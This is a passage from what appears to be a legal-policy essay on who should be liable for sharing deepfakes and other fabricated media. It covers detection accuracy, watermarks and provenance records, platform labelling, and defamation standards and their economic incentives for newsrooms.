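Still, a "should have known" standard can apply to sympathetic people. Bethany Austin, of Illinois, found nude pictures that another woman had sent to Austin's fiancé. After he told relatives that the engagement had ended because Austin was crazy, she sent them a letter with the messages and pictures. Prosecutors charged her under a state law that covered anyone who "should have known" that the person pictured had not consented. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law.

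In 2023, the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* that a state cannot convict someone of making threats without showing that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would see the statements as threats. The decision does not cover intimate images, but it makes a felony based on carelessness more vulnerable to challenge. Florida's "should have known" test is better suited to awarding damages than to imposing prison sentences, and prosecutors would lose little by having to prove recklessness.

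South Korea debated whether to include the word "knowingly" in a similar law in September 2024, after a wave of sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, teachers and soldiers on the messaging app Telegram. The bill made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. The legislature's judiciary committee added the word, which already appeared in the country's law on sexual material involving children. Supporters of the word worried about people who opened a file without realising what it was. Critics replied that offenders would say they had not known. The full assembly removed the word a day later and passed the bill.

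The removal probably changed less than either side suggested. Korean criminal law generally does not punish people who are unaware of the facts that make an act criminal, so prosecutors still have to prove some awareness. Without the extra word, however, they can argue that the defendant only needed to realise the video might be a deepfake and watch it anyway. That standard is closer to recklessness than to carelessness, and it is a sensible minimum for a law that punishes people just for watching a video.

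Fakes that are both intimate and political, such as a fabricated sex tape of a candidate, are harder cases. Voters may have a legitimate interest in the allegation, and someone who believes the tape may want to warn them. She can do so without attaching the video, so the law can apply the stricter consent rule to the images and the ordinary defamation standard to her words about the candidate.

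## Whether amplifiers can tell that media is fabricated

A court that asks whether someone should have known an image was fake assumes there was something to notice. In practice, proving reckless disregard depends on the same assumption, because claimants usually show that a person had doubts by pointing to what must have caused them. If a fabricated clip looks real and has no label, even careful viewers will believe it.

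### What people can see and hear

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short silent videos each, all of ordinary scenes related to health, the environment or entertainment. Half were genuine, and half came from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Viewers classified 62.5% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video classified 60% correctly. They recognised only 43% of the clips generated from a written prompt alone, and they mistook about half of the genuine nature footage for AI.

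Results for still images vary more. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), over 12,500 people played an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers and got 62% of about 287,000 judgments right. Pavão chose difficult pictures for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), and 165 users got 54% right. The best recent result is from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which 1,664 volunteers averaged 85.2% on portraits. The fakes came from two generators available in July 2025. Accuracy in that study fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year on phones and 0.2 on computers. At that rate, a 60-year-old using a phone would score about 24 points below a 20-year-old using one.

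Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 lay participants on the kind of picture people send in to support a complaint or an insurance claim, such as a dented car or a cracked screen. Participants were right 64.8% of the time at telling whether a picture was genuine. On pictures from three of the strongest generators, they did no better than guessing (48% to 53%). They also judged 35.8% of the genuine photographs to be fake, including more than half of the genuine receipts. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time, probably because people spent longer on the hard ones.

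Some fakes are still easy to spot. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants spotted a few of the AI pictures almost every time because of an obvious flaw. Genuine photographs rarely contain anything that proves as clearly that they are real, so people can rarely be almost certain that a photograph is genuine just by looking at it.

People also struggle to recognise cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a cheap commercial tool. Three hundred listeners recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real. Other listeners, who weren't told that AI was involved, heard a real speaker and a clone of the same speaker, and about 80% of the time they thought they were hearing one person. Listeners in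 *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) scored below chance on excerpts from scam calls.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people are not reliably better than chance at identifying AI-generated content. But most of those studies were about text, and in all three studies of voices, listeners did clearly better than chance.

These tests may overestimate how well ordinary sharers spot fakes, because they tell people to look for them. In one small study that Ramos includes, people chatting by text could tell a human from an AI 85% of the time if they knew their partner might be a machine, and 52% of the time if they did not. Most people scrolling through a feed have had no warning. But the tests also remove useful context, such as who posted the item and whether anyone else reported the event. Familiarity also helps. Barrington and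 colleagues mention a large study of fabricated speeches by politicians in which people were right at least 80% of the time.

If nearly 40% of people who are looking for fakes miss a good one, a court can hardly call it unreasonable to miss one by eye. Jurors who already know the clip is fake may still think the defendant should have noticed. She could respond with a survey, as companies do in trademark cases to show whether shoppers confuse two brands. Her expert would mix the clip with genuine ones, show them to strangers, and report how many believed it was real.

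### Why people share without checking

People who are bad at spotting fakes are nearly as confident as people who are good at it. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of viewers got 45% right and were on average 62% certain of their answers. The most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% certain. A standard that requires serious doubts will therefore excuse many of the people most likely to be fooled. Viewers whose certainty exceeded their accuracy also said they were more willing to share the videos, especially the ones they took for genuine. This is only a correlation, and no one in the experiment shared any videos.

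Other people share an item without considering whether it is true. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed Americans true and false headlines. Participants rated false headlines that suited their politics as accurate 18% of the time, but would consider sharing them 37% of the time. Most also said that accuracy mattered more to them than anything else when they shared. In a later experiment, the researchers attributed about half of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, a third to mistaken belief, and the remaining 16% to people who would share a headline they knew was false.

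If fabricated clips follow the same pattern, a rule that requires actual knowledge would reach about a sixth of the people who share them. The largest group would resemble the indifferent sharers Pfefferkorn describes, except that people in this group care about accuracy when reminded of it. Habit seems to explain some of the inattention. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) found in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits spread 30% to 40% of the false headlines in their experiments.

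Reminders to think about accuracy slightly change what people share. Pennycook and his colleagues privately messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites, and asked them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. The quality of the news sources those users shared improved over the next day. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants and found that such prompts cut people's willingness to share false headlines by about a tenth. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated one of the original experiments and found a smaller effect.

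All of these experiments used headlines, and a reminder may do less for video. Someone who stops to think about an absurd headline can use what she knows about the world, but a fabricated clip of a plausible event may look just as real the second time. At most, a reminder can make her search for another report or decide not to post. A general reminder also tells her nothing about the clip in front of her, so a court should not treat it as a reason to doubt that clip, though it could treat a note on the post disputing the clip as one.

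### Two photographs of Mitch McConnell

On 7 July 2026, when Senator Mitch McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after going into hospital, an account on X posted a picture of him on life support. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) describes running the picture through OpenAI's public checking tool, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI's image generator also adds. The picture also showed tubes merging into one another, and no news outlet had reported that the senator was on life support.

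On 12 July McConnell's office released a genuine photograph of him in a rehabilitation centre with his wife, Elaine Chao. The activist Laura Loomer was among those who suggested that AI had made it. Grok, X's chatbot, wrongly dated the picture to 2023. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) reports that two forensic experts found no sign of AI, that Google's and OpenAI's tools detected no watermark, and that no earlier copy seemed to exist online. Sceptics had pointed to blurred print on the newspaper in McConnell's hand. One of the experts, Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, said that ordinary cameras blur small text in this way. The page also appeared to match that day's Washington Post sports section.

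*What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) uses the two pictures to show how uneven the tools' results are. One check established that the first was fake. For the second, some tools found no trace of AI and others reported a low probability of it, but none could prove the photograph genuine.

A newsroom that published the first picture without trying a free public tool would have been careless, but an ordinary sharer may never have heard of the tool. No such test existed for the second picture. The best evidence was a named office that took responsibility for the photograph and a newspaper page that others could look up, neither of which required forensic software.

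### Detection software in a newsroom

Most software for detecting AI images estimates from the picture itself, not from a watermark, whether a generator made it. Its accuracy depends heavily on what has happened to the file. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested detectors under three conditions. One detector, DNF, caught about 91% of the fakes in the first two conditions but 0.05% in the third, where it labeled nearly every image real. Another, GramNet, caught 79% of the fakes in the third condition but also flagged 38% of the genuine images.

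At its error rates, GramNet would flag about 8 of the 10 fakes and 34 of the 90 genuine items that the newsroom received on the night of the riot, so only about one flagged item in five would be fake. An editor who published a flagged picture after a witness confirmed it would not have been careless. An editor who relied on DNF's all-clear would have learned almost nothing, because in that condition DNF also cleared nearly every fake.

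Tan and colleagues tested four then-current chatbots on the same evidence photographs. In 800 attempts, none of them called a genuine photograph fake. But they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect, and the more confident a chatbot's answer was, the less likely it was to be right. Newer chatbots may do better, but they will also face newer generators. On these results, a chatbot's answer deserves attention when it calls a picture synthetic but very little when it calls a picture real.

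Journalists also have trouble using the scores. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 workshop of reporters, researchers and technologists organised by Princeton and New York University. Reporters there said a 70% rating that an image is not AI-generated is little use to them, because they have to decide whether to run the image and often cannot explain where the number came from. Chen, who wrote a newsroom guide after the workshop, recommends treating each tool as one step in a longer process. Snopes, a fact-checking site, uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but does not recommend relying on it alone.

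A court should treat a detector's flag as a reason to check further. Someone who saw the flag and didn't check may well have been careless. Failing to run a detector is much weaker evidence of carelessness, unless the claimant can show that a particular tool would have caught the fake and seldom gives false alarms. For now, watermark checkers come closest to meeting that test.

### How files lose their provenance records and watermarks

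A provenance record documents a file's history. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. In outline, it works like this:

1. A camera or program that supports the standard attaches a record of how it made the file. It calculates a short code from the image data and signs the record and the code with a secret key.
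2. Each editing program that supports the standard adds an entry for its changes and signs again.
3. The publisher can add a signature of its own.
4. A reader's software checks the signatures and recalculates the code. If the code does not match, someone has altered the file since the last signature.

The record can disappear at almost every stage. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose photo software deleted the records until staff persuaded the supplier to fix it. Even then, the organisation's publishing system did not support the standard, so readers saw the pictures without the records. Social media platforms regularly strip the records from uploads, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. Many freelancers' cameras never add a record. News organisations sometimes give photographers in hostile places cameras without the feature, because a government could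 use the data to track them.

Even an intact record shows only a file's origin and edit history. A genuine photograph of a missile fragment outside a school does not establish whose missile it was.

An invisible watermark works differently:

1. The generator makes tiny changes to the picture in a pattern that people cannot see.
2. The pattern is part of the image, so it can survive copying. The one in the fake McConnell picture survived screenshots on Reddit and X.
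3. Anyone can upload the picture to Google's or OpenAI's checker, which looks for the pattern.

The checker can find only watermarks that participating generators add. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds none, or try to damage the watermark by editing the image.

Platforms can also use fingerprinting, which compares an upload with a stored code for a known fake. This does not help the first person who sees a fake, but it is well suited to finding copies after a complaint. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, assessed all three methods. According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), the study found that none of them can reliably separate AI-made from authentic media by itself, and that relying too heavily on any one could mislead the public. The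 essay *The Authenticity Challenge* suggests, more hopefully, that publishing provenance records could become as routine for journalists as citing sources.

### Whether platforms label fakes

Platforms could check media for their users by reading provenance records and watermarks when files are uploaded and showing a label. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had put on major platforms were correctly labeled. The same month, the Washington Post tested eight platforms by uploading a Sora video that carried a provenance record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where few viewers look.

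Platforms also sometimes label real media as AI-generated. In 2024 Meta reworded its "Made with AI" label after photographers complained that it appeared on genuine pictures they had only retouched.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, creates two relevant duties. Companies that provide generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial, though EU negotiators agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for works that are evidently artistic or satirical. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

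Neither duty applies to someone merely for amplifying a deepfake. A station that airs somebody else's deepfake has not used the generator, and the Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Digital Services Act separately lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce the risks their services create. Together, these rules should mean that people who share media in Europe see more labels. They will not make an unlabelled clip trustworthy, because someone who fabricates footage of a bribe is unlikely to disclose it, and, as The Decoder points out, laws of this kind assume that the marking technology works better than Microsoft's researchers found.

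### Ignoring a genuine recording

Doubt about recordings also helps people who want to reject genuine ones. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among people who had seen it on video. The experiments predate today's generators, and the reaction to the genuine McConnell photograph suggests that visual evidence no longer persuades everyone.

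Joseph Kroetsch, a media lawyer at the firm Boies Schiller Flexner, thinks the same doubt will protect reporters. Claimants often prove actual malice by showing that the defendant had evidence contradicting the story. That inference is weaker if the evidence is a recording and anyone with a phone can fabricate one, because the reporter may honestly think it is fake. In *Harte-Hanks*, a newspaper had not listened to a candidate's tapes, and said its sources had told it that the candidate had switched the recorder on and off selectively. The Supreme Court answered that anyone who listened would have noticed the switching. Kroetsch points out that listeners might not notice a cloned voice, so a future court may find it harder to blame a reporter whose source says the tape is fake. He worries that this will make the press seem unaccountable and lead more people to want to abolish the actual malice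 standard.

His argument is strong when a reporter has examined a recording and disbelieved it. Suppose the senator's office sends the producer the hotel's own footage, and she watches it and decides that the senator's staff fabricated it. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues mistook a third of real voices for AI, so her mistake is believable. Without other evidence of what the producer thought, the senator would struggle to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

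The argument that people can't tell when media is fabricated is weaker for a producer who never opens the file. She has no opinion about that footage, only a general belief that recordings can be fake. The footage might also contain facts she could check without trusting it, such as who else was at the table, and she could call the hotel that supposedly sent the file and ask whether it did. The newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* also failed to interview the witness's sister, and better voice cloning would not excuse that.

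Kroetsch's argument is much weaker when the story also depends on a recording. A producer who says she ignored the hotel's footage because anyone can fake a video has admitted a reason to doubt the anonymous video she aired. The senator had a motive to fabricate a defense, but someone who wanted to ruin the senator had a motive to fabricate the bribe, and the hotel is a much better source than an anonymous account. The argument will therefore help reporters who relied on a human witness, as the Ohio newspaper did, more than people who pass on fabricated media.

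### Which signs should count

A sign of fabrication counts under the actual malice standard only if the amplifier noticed it or deliberately avoided it, while negligence also covers signs she should have noticed. The common signs rank roughly as follows.

| Sign | Is it a fair reason to doubt the item? |
|---|---|
| A legible AI or parody label on the copy she saw | Yes, for anyone |
| A match from a watermark checker | Yes, for anyone who saw the result; a newsroom should run the check |
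| A reverse image search that finds an older original | Yes, for anyone who saw the result; a newsroom should search |
| A reverse image search that finds nothing | No |
| No other report of a public event | Yes for a newsroom, and for anyone if the event is very big |
| A bare denial | Not enough alone, but a newsroom should ask for evidence |
| A denial with evidence she can check | Yes, once she receives it |
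| A missing provenance record or label | No |
| Blurred text or odd hands | Weak; a reason to look further |

A label is the fairest sign of fabrication to use against an ordinary person, because reading it takes no skill. It has to be on the copy she saw, as it was on Chris Cuomo's, because visible marks are often easy to remove. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports that deepfake videos can still influence viewers who have seen a warning, so sharing a labeled video can still do harm. Even so, the label establishes what the sharer could have known.

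People often misread a reverse image search that finds nothing. The search looks for earlier copies of a picture, and a new genuine photograph has none. The search on McConnell's real photograph found nothing, which supported his office's account that the picture was new. A search is useful when it finds an earlier copy, such as the same burning building in a report from another country three years earlier.

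How strongly missing news coverage suggests that a clip is fabricated depends on what the clip shows. For an event with many witnesses, such as the supposed sinking of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, PolitiFact suggests asking whether only one video or angle exists. News outlets would also widely report a Federal Reserve chair's resignation within minutes. Missing coverage is much weaker evidence against a clip of a private dinner or a hospital room. McConnell's office, for example, was the only source of the genuine photograph.

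Jurors will probably want to give flaws in a picture more weight than they deserve. The blurred newspaper in McConnell's hand fooled people who were looking for fakery, and participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected half the real receipts they saw. Misspelled words in an official seal are better evidence because anyone can look up the real seal and compare.

A missing provenance record should not currently count against anyone, even a newsroom. Treating it as suspicious would most hurt freelancers and photographers in dangerous places, and it would give any official caught on an ordinary phone video an excuse to dismiss the video. That could change for particular sources. If a news agency signed every picture it distributed and its customers' software kept the signatures, an editor who received an unsigned picture under the agency's name would have a good reason to call the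 agency.

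## Does stricter liability lead to more checking or less reporting?

An editor who fears a lawsuit over an unverified clip can check it or leave it out. Supporters of a duty to check hope she will check it, while defenders of the actual malice standard expect her to leave it out. Her choice depends on how valuable the clip is to her outlet, how much time and money a check takes, and how far the check lowers the risk of losing in court.

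### One clip and two possible claimants

Suppose a stranger sends a local news site a video of a woman shredding ballots. She may be a temporary poll worker, who in most states would have to prove only negligence to win a defamation suit, or the county's elections director, who would have to prove actual malice. The editor can drop the video, publish it unchecked, or check it and publish it unless the check shows it is fake.

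Publishing is worth B to the site, in audience and revenue. If the editor publishes without checking, she should subtract the expected damages from B. The expected damages are the chance that the clip is fake, times the chance that a court holds the site liable for a fake, times the award. If she checks, she spends c whatever the result and earns B only if the clip passes. But the expected damages fall, because the check removes some fakes and makes the site look careful if a fake gets through.

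The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show how the incentives work:

- B is $5,000, and the award would be $500,000.
- The clip has a 10% chance of being fake.
- A check catches 60% of fakes and never rejects a genuine clip.
- Under negligence, a court would hold the site liable for 30% of unchecked fakes and 5% of fakes that had passed a check.
- Under actual malice, it would hold the site liable for 1% of fakes, checked or not.

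In the poll worker example, an editor who publishes the clip unchecked faces expected damages of 10% × 30% × $500,000, or $15,000, three times what the clip is worth. If she checks, 94 of every 100 such clips pass, including 4 fakes. She then earns $4,700 on average and faces expected damages of 4% × 5% × $500,000, or $1,000, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than $3,700.

| Woman in the video | Cost of a check | Drop | Publish unchecked | Check, publish if it passes |
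|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll worker (negligence) | $2,000 | $0 | −$10,000 | **$1,700** |
| Poll worker (negligence) | $6,000 | **$0** | −$10,000 | −$2,300 |
| Elections director (actual malice) | $2,000 | $0 | **$4,500** | $2,500 |
| Elections director (actual malice) | $6,000 | $0 | **$4,500** | −$1,500 |

A negligence standard can produce both predicted results, more checking and less reporting, depending on the price of a check. If a check costs $2,000, the editor checks the video and publishes it. If it costs $6,000, she drops the video even though it is 90% likely to be genuine. Under an actual malice standard, she publishes without checking at either price. Even a free check would gain her nothing on these numbers, because it would save $300 in expected damages but lose $300 in audience value from the fakes it removed.

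Editors do check clips of officials, partly because airing a fake is embarrassing. If each fake costs the site more than about $33,000 in lost trust, the $2,000 check saves money even under the actual malice standard. A national broadcaster could easily lose that much, but an anonymous partisan account has no reputation to protect.

The result in the poll worker's case depends on how much credit jurors give for checking. Suppose they hold the site liable for 15% of checked fakes instead of 5%. Expected damages on a checked clip rise to $3,000, and the editor drops the clip even if a check costs only $2,000. Tripling the award to $1.5 million at the 5% rate has the same effect. A court that wants more checking should therefore make clear which checks are enough, since raising the award mostly encourages editors to drop stories.

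Cheaper fabrication has a similar effect. If 40% of such videos were fake, the editor would drop the poll worker's video even if checking were free. She could still profit from publishing the director's video unchecked if her chance of being held liable for a fake stayed at 1%. That chance might rise, because it would be harder for her to deny having had doubts.

### Why an editor may prefer not to know

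Justice White conceded in *St. Amant* that people could say his test put "a premium on ignorance". The 1% figure in the example hides this problem because it assumes that a check never leaves the editor in doubt, when real checks often do.

Suppose instead that the site's verification desk answers "looks off" for 20 of every 100 clips (6 of the 10 fakes and 14 of the 90 genuine ones). An editor who airs one of these clips after reading that message leaves written evidence of her doubts, so her chance of liability if the clip is fake might be 40%. Her expected damages per clip would be 30% × 40% × $500,000, or $60,000, so she drops all 20. Averaged over the 100 clips, the desk costs the site $1,000 per clip in lost audience and saves $300 in expected damages, so the site would be $700 per clip better off without the desk.

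If the same clips showed poll workers, the site would earn an average of $3,000 a clip by using the desk, before the cost of checking, and lose an average of $10,000 a clip by publishing without it. A negligence rule can make a check worthwhile even if it raises many false alarms.

The *Harte-Hanks* decision limits the incentive not to check, because a publisher who already has reason to question a story and deliberately avoids the obvious source risks liability. But an editor who never sends a clip to the verification desk has no reason to question it yet. The incentive is therefore strongest for routine early checks, which often take the least effort. The actual malice standard may also encourage poor communication inside a newsroom, because a station is safer from liability if the verification desk's doubts never reach the producer.

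Journalists do not necessarily act this way. A reporter who expects research to support her story, as Drew Harwell's research did, has a reason to do it. The incentive not to look matters most for an editor who suspects the answer will be unwelcome, or who has never had to think about it.

### The cost of winning

An outlet has to pay its lawyers even if the clip is genuine and it wins the case. Suppose any published video of the elections director, real or fake, has a 2% chance of provoking a lawsuit that costs $200,000 to defend. That adds $4,000 in expected costs, so publishing unchecked is now worth only $500 to the site. At 3%, the added cost is $6,000 and the editor drops the video. An outlet can therefore withhold a true story about an official even though it would be very unlikely to lose under the actual malice standard.

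These costs can be much higher. In 2015 the magazine Mother Jones defeated a defamation suit by Frank VanderSloot, a billionaire political donor. It said the case had cost it and its insurer at least $2.5 million.

The actual malice standard lets judges end some cases early, but it also makes the evidence expensive to gather, because that evidence consists largely of what journalists thought and told one another. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) the Supreme Court allowed claimants to question journalists about both. The standard may also do little to discourage some claimants from suing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, by Renas, Hartmann and Walker, cites research in which most libel claimants cared more about restoring their reputations or punishing the media than about money. Few of the public figures won, but the vast majority would still have sued had they known the result.

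*Defamation, Disinformation, and the Press Function* (2024) argues that a lower standard would burden the wrong people. Anonymous sharers are hard to find and can seldom pay, and Section 230 protects platforms. Claimants would therefore sue news organisations, which have insurance and assets and are the most likely to correct falsehoods. This is a strong reason to doubt that easier lawsuits would reduce fabricated content on social media. It is a weaker objection to requiring newsrooms to check what they air, because that duty is meant to change how newsrooms behave.

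Insurance protects outlets from ruin but can remove the reason to check. Suppose the site's insurer pays everything above the first $50,000 of any award. In the poll worker's case, publishing unchecked is now worth $3,500 and checking, at a cost of $2,000, is worth $2,600, so the editor publishes unchecked under a negligence rule. An insurer can restore the incentive to check by charging more after a claim or by requiring legal review.

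More than half the American states have tried to cut the cost of defense with anti-SLAPP laws. A SLAPP is a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", meaning a weak claim that a powerful person or company brings to wear down a critic. California's law works roughly as follows:

1. The defendant shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The exchange of evidence normally stops at this point.
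2. The claimant must then produce evidence that would be enough to win if a jury believed it.
3. If she can't, the judge dismisses the claim and orders her to pay the defendant's legal fees.

The fees can be large. In 2021 a federal judge ordered the charity Planet Aid to pay nearly $2 million to the Center for Investigative Reporting, whose reporting it had challenged. But federal courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court, so a claimant may be able to avoid those laws by choosing where to sue. Britain's first such law, passed in 2023, covers only reporting on economic crime.

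Disputed recordings may weaken anti-SLAPP laws. Suppose the ballot video is genuine, but the woman in it swears that it is fake. At the second step a judge does not normally weigh the two sides' evidence, so her sworn statement might be enough to put the video's authenticity in dispute. If she is the elections director, the case should still end at that step, because she probably has no evidence that the editor doubted the video. If she is a poll worker, an expert's statement that a careful newsroom would have called her might let the case continue. These laws therefore protect outlets best when the claimant must prove actual malice. A legislature that extended negligence to officials could offset some of the extra cost by requiring an early ruling on whether the video is genuine and making the loser pay for it.

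### What the economics of libel adds

If the site publishes a genuine video of the director shredding ballots, it earns its $5,000, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Rival outlets repeat the story, and every voter gains from the exposure of fraud. *Optimal Liability for Libel* (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002) builds its model around this difference between private and public benefit. It concludes that a newspaper left to itself will be too reluctant to publish and will also spend too little on checking what it does publish.

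In their example, a newspaper gets a tip about a politician's affair. The tip is 70% likely to be true, and the story would earn the newspaper $50,000. The editor can spend $10,000 on an investigation that has a 60% chance of settling the matter, or $20,000 on one with an 80% chance. If the investigation does not settle it, the investigator's report is no better than the tip. The newspaper pays damages whenever it publishes a false story, however careful it was. Its best choice changes as the damages rise:

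| Damages for a false story | What the newspaper does |
|---|---|
| Below about $116,000 | Publishes without checking |
| About $116,000 to $238,000 | Spends $10,000 on checking |
| About $238,000 to $357,000 | Spends $20,000 on checking |
| Above about $357,000 | Drops the story without checking |

As liability gets stricter, it first leads to more checking and then to less reporting. To address this, Bar-Gill and Hamdani would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story, rather than the harm the false one did, if the story is worth checking.

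The reasoning is short. Let φ be the chance that the story is true, b the public benefit if the newspaper publishes it and it is true, and d the damages if it is false. Let P′(x) be how much one more dollar of checking raises the chance of settling the matter, when the newspaper has already spent x. Society gains from each extra dollar until

φ(1 − φ) × b × P′(x) = 1.

The newspaper gains from each extra dollar until

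φ(1 − φ) × d × P′(x) = 1.

The two amounts of checking match when d equals b. A penalty for a false story affects a newspaper's spending on checks just as a reward for a true story would.

For fabricated media, the term φ(1 − φ) is 0.09 when a tenth of clips are fake and 0.25 when half are. In this model, an extra dollar of checking therefore becomes nearly three times as valuable as the share of fakes rises from a tenth to a half. Above a half, the value falls, because a check is of little use when almost everything is fake.

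Some stories, such as an anonymous recording of a private dinner, are not worth checking because no available check would show whether they are true. Bar-Gill and Hamdani would impose no damages for these stories if the expected public benefit exceeds the harm, and otherwise damages high enough to prevent publication. The rule would require a court to weigh the value of exposing bribery, discounted by the chance that the recording is fake, against the damage to the senator.

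Courts could hardly estimate the dollar value of a true story about election fraud, and the most important stories would carry the highest damages. Bar-Gill and Hamdani recognise the second problem. In their example, a newspaper ought to check a story whose public benefit is between about $357,000 and $595,000, but damages equal to that benefit would make it drop the story. They also assume that a story harms its subject equally whether it is true or false, and that a court can always find out which it was. The Supreme Court's *Gertz* decision would rule out much of the scheme, because it forbids liability without fault for stories about public matters. The more practical lesson is that a single level of damages cannot produce the right amount of both checking and publishing, so the law should treat clips that are easy to check differently from those that can't be checked.

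Liability may also affect how much viewers believe. In *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, Arbel and Mungan (2019) imagine 100 restaurants that claim to use organic food, 20 of them falsely. Each customer meets a former employee on the way in. Sixty of these employees tell the truth, and 40 hold grudges and would like to condemn the restaurant whatever it serves.

With no defamation law, customers hear 52 bad reviews, of which 20 are accurate. Because only 38% of bad reviews are accurate, customers who will accept a 40% risk eat at those restaurants anyway. A strict law deters half the people who would lie out of a grudge. Customers then hear 36 bad reviews, of which the same 20, or about 56%, are accurate. They start to believe bad reviews and avoid all 36 restaurants, including 16 that did nothing wrong and would have kept their customers without the law.

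The same thing could happen to the elections director. If strict liability made local news more accurate, viewers would trust it more, and a fake that still got through would do her more damage. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. Arbel and Mungan acknowledge that customers willing to accept an 80% risk would eat at every restaurant under either law. They also focus on individuals rather than media outlets, and their speakers know the truth and choose whether to lie, unlike an editor who has been fooled. Sunstein (2020), in *Falsehoods and the First Amendment*, calls people "credulous Bayesians", who update their beliefs on what they hear without allowing enough for how unreliable the source may be. If he is right, viewers will believe much of what unaccountable speakers tell them, and a weak law will protect the director less than the restaurant example suggests.

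A later mathematical model in *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences* (Arbel and Mungan, 2023) accounts for courts' mistakes. In this model, moderate regulation does better than very lax or very strict regulation, and the best standard is laxer when audiences adjust their trust according to the law.

Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, also warn that rules more favourable to claimants can make things worse for victims. But they stress a "warming effect" too: liability can make statements more credible, which may lead to more and better speech. An official who dismisses a real recording as AI will find it harder to persuade viewers if they know the station would have had to pay damages for airing a fake. Hemel and Porat also consider letting speakers or victims choose which liability rules apply to them. A station might, for example, accept liability without fault for clips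 it marks "verified" and keep the ordinary rules for the rest, so that viewers know which clips it is willing to vouch for.

### What studies of newsrooms have found

Justice White doubted that libel suits by private people were stopping the press from publishing the truth. "I know of no hard facts to support that proposition," he wrote in his dissent in *Gertz*.

Sullivan's suit against the New York Times was one of 11 that Alabama officials brought over reporting on their state, and the suits together sought more than $5.5 million. *Defamation, Disinformation, and the Press Function* notes that the Times responded by keeping its correspondents out of Alabama for a year. Alabama's law did not require the officials to prove fault, so careful checking would not have protected the Times from liability for an honest mistake.

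Renas and colleagues tried to measure directly how the fault standard affects editors' willingness to publish. In early 1986 they wrote to the managing editors of all 1,688 general daily newspapers in the United States and received 206 usable replies. The editors rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to publish each of four invented items about local officials under actual malice, negligence and strict liability. One item reported a council meeting at which a citizen called the mayor the city's biggest slumlord.

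Replacing the actual malice standard with negligence changed the answers of 23% to 34% of editors, depending on the item. Replacing it with strict liability changed the answers of 36% to 50%. Editors who were unsure whether to publish were generally the most affected. Papers with competitors were less affected than those without, and large papers were no less affected than small ones. Papers that had been sued without paying damages were more affected than papers that had never been sued. About nine in ten papers carried libel insurance, but Renas and colleagues found no sign that it made editors bolder, possibly because cautious papers were more likely to buy it.

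This is the most direct evidence on the choice between negligence and actual malice, and it has serious limits:

- Only 12% of editors replied, and those who worried about libel may have been keener to answer.
- The editors were predicting how they would behave under rules that did not apply to them.
- Renas and colleagues counted any change of rating, so an editor who went from 10 to 9 counts the same as one who went from 10 to 0.
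- They told editors to assume that the paper had followed its normal procedures.

The survey gave editors no way to say that they would have made two more calls and then published, so it could detect less reporting but not more checking. Even so, at least two-thirds of editors gave the same answer under a negligence standard as under actual malice.

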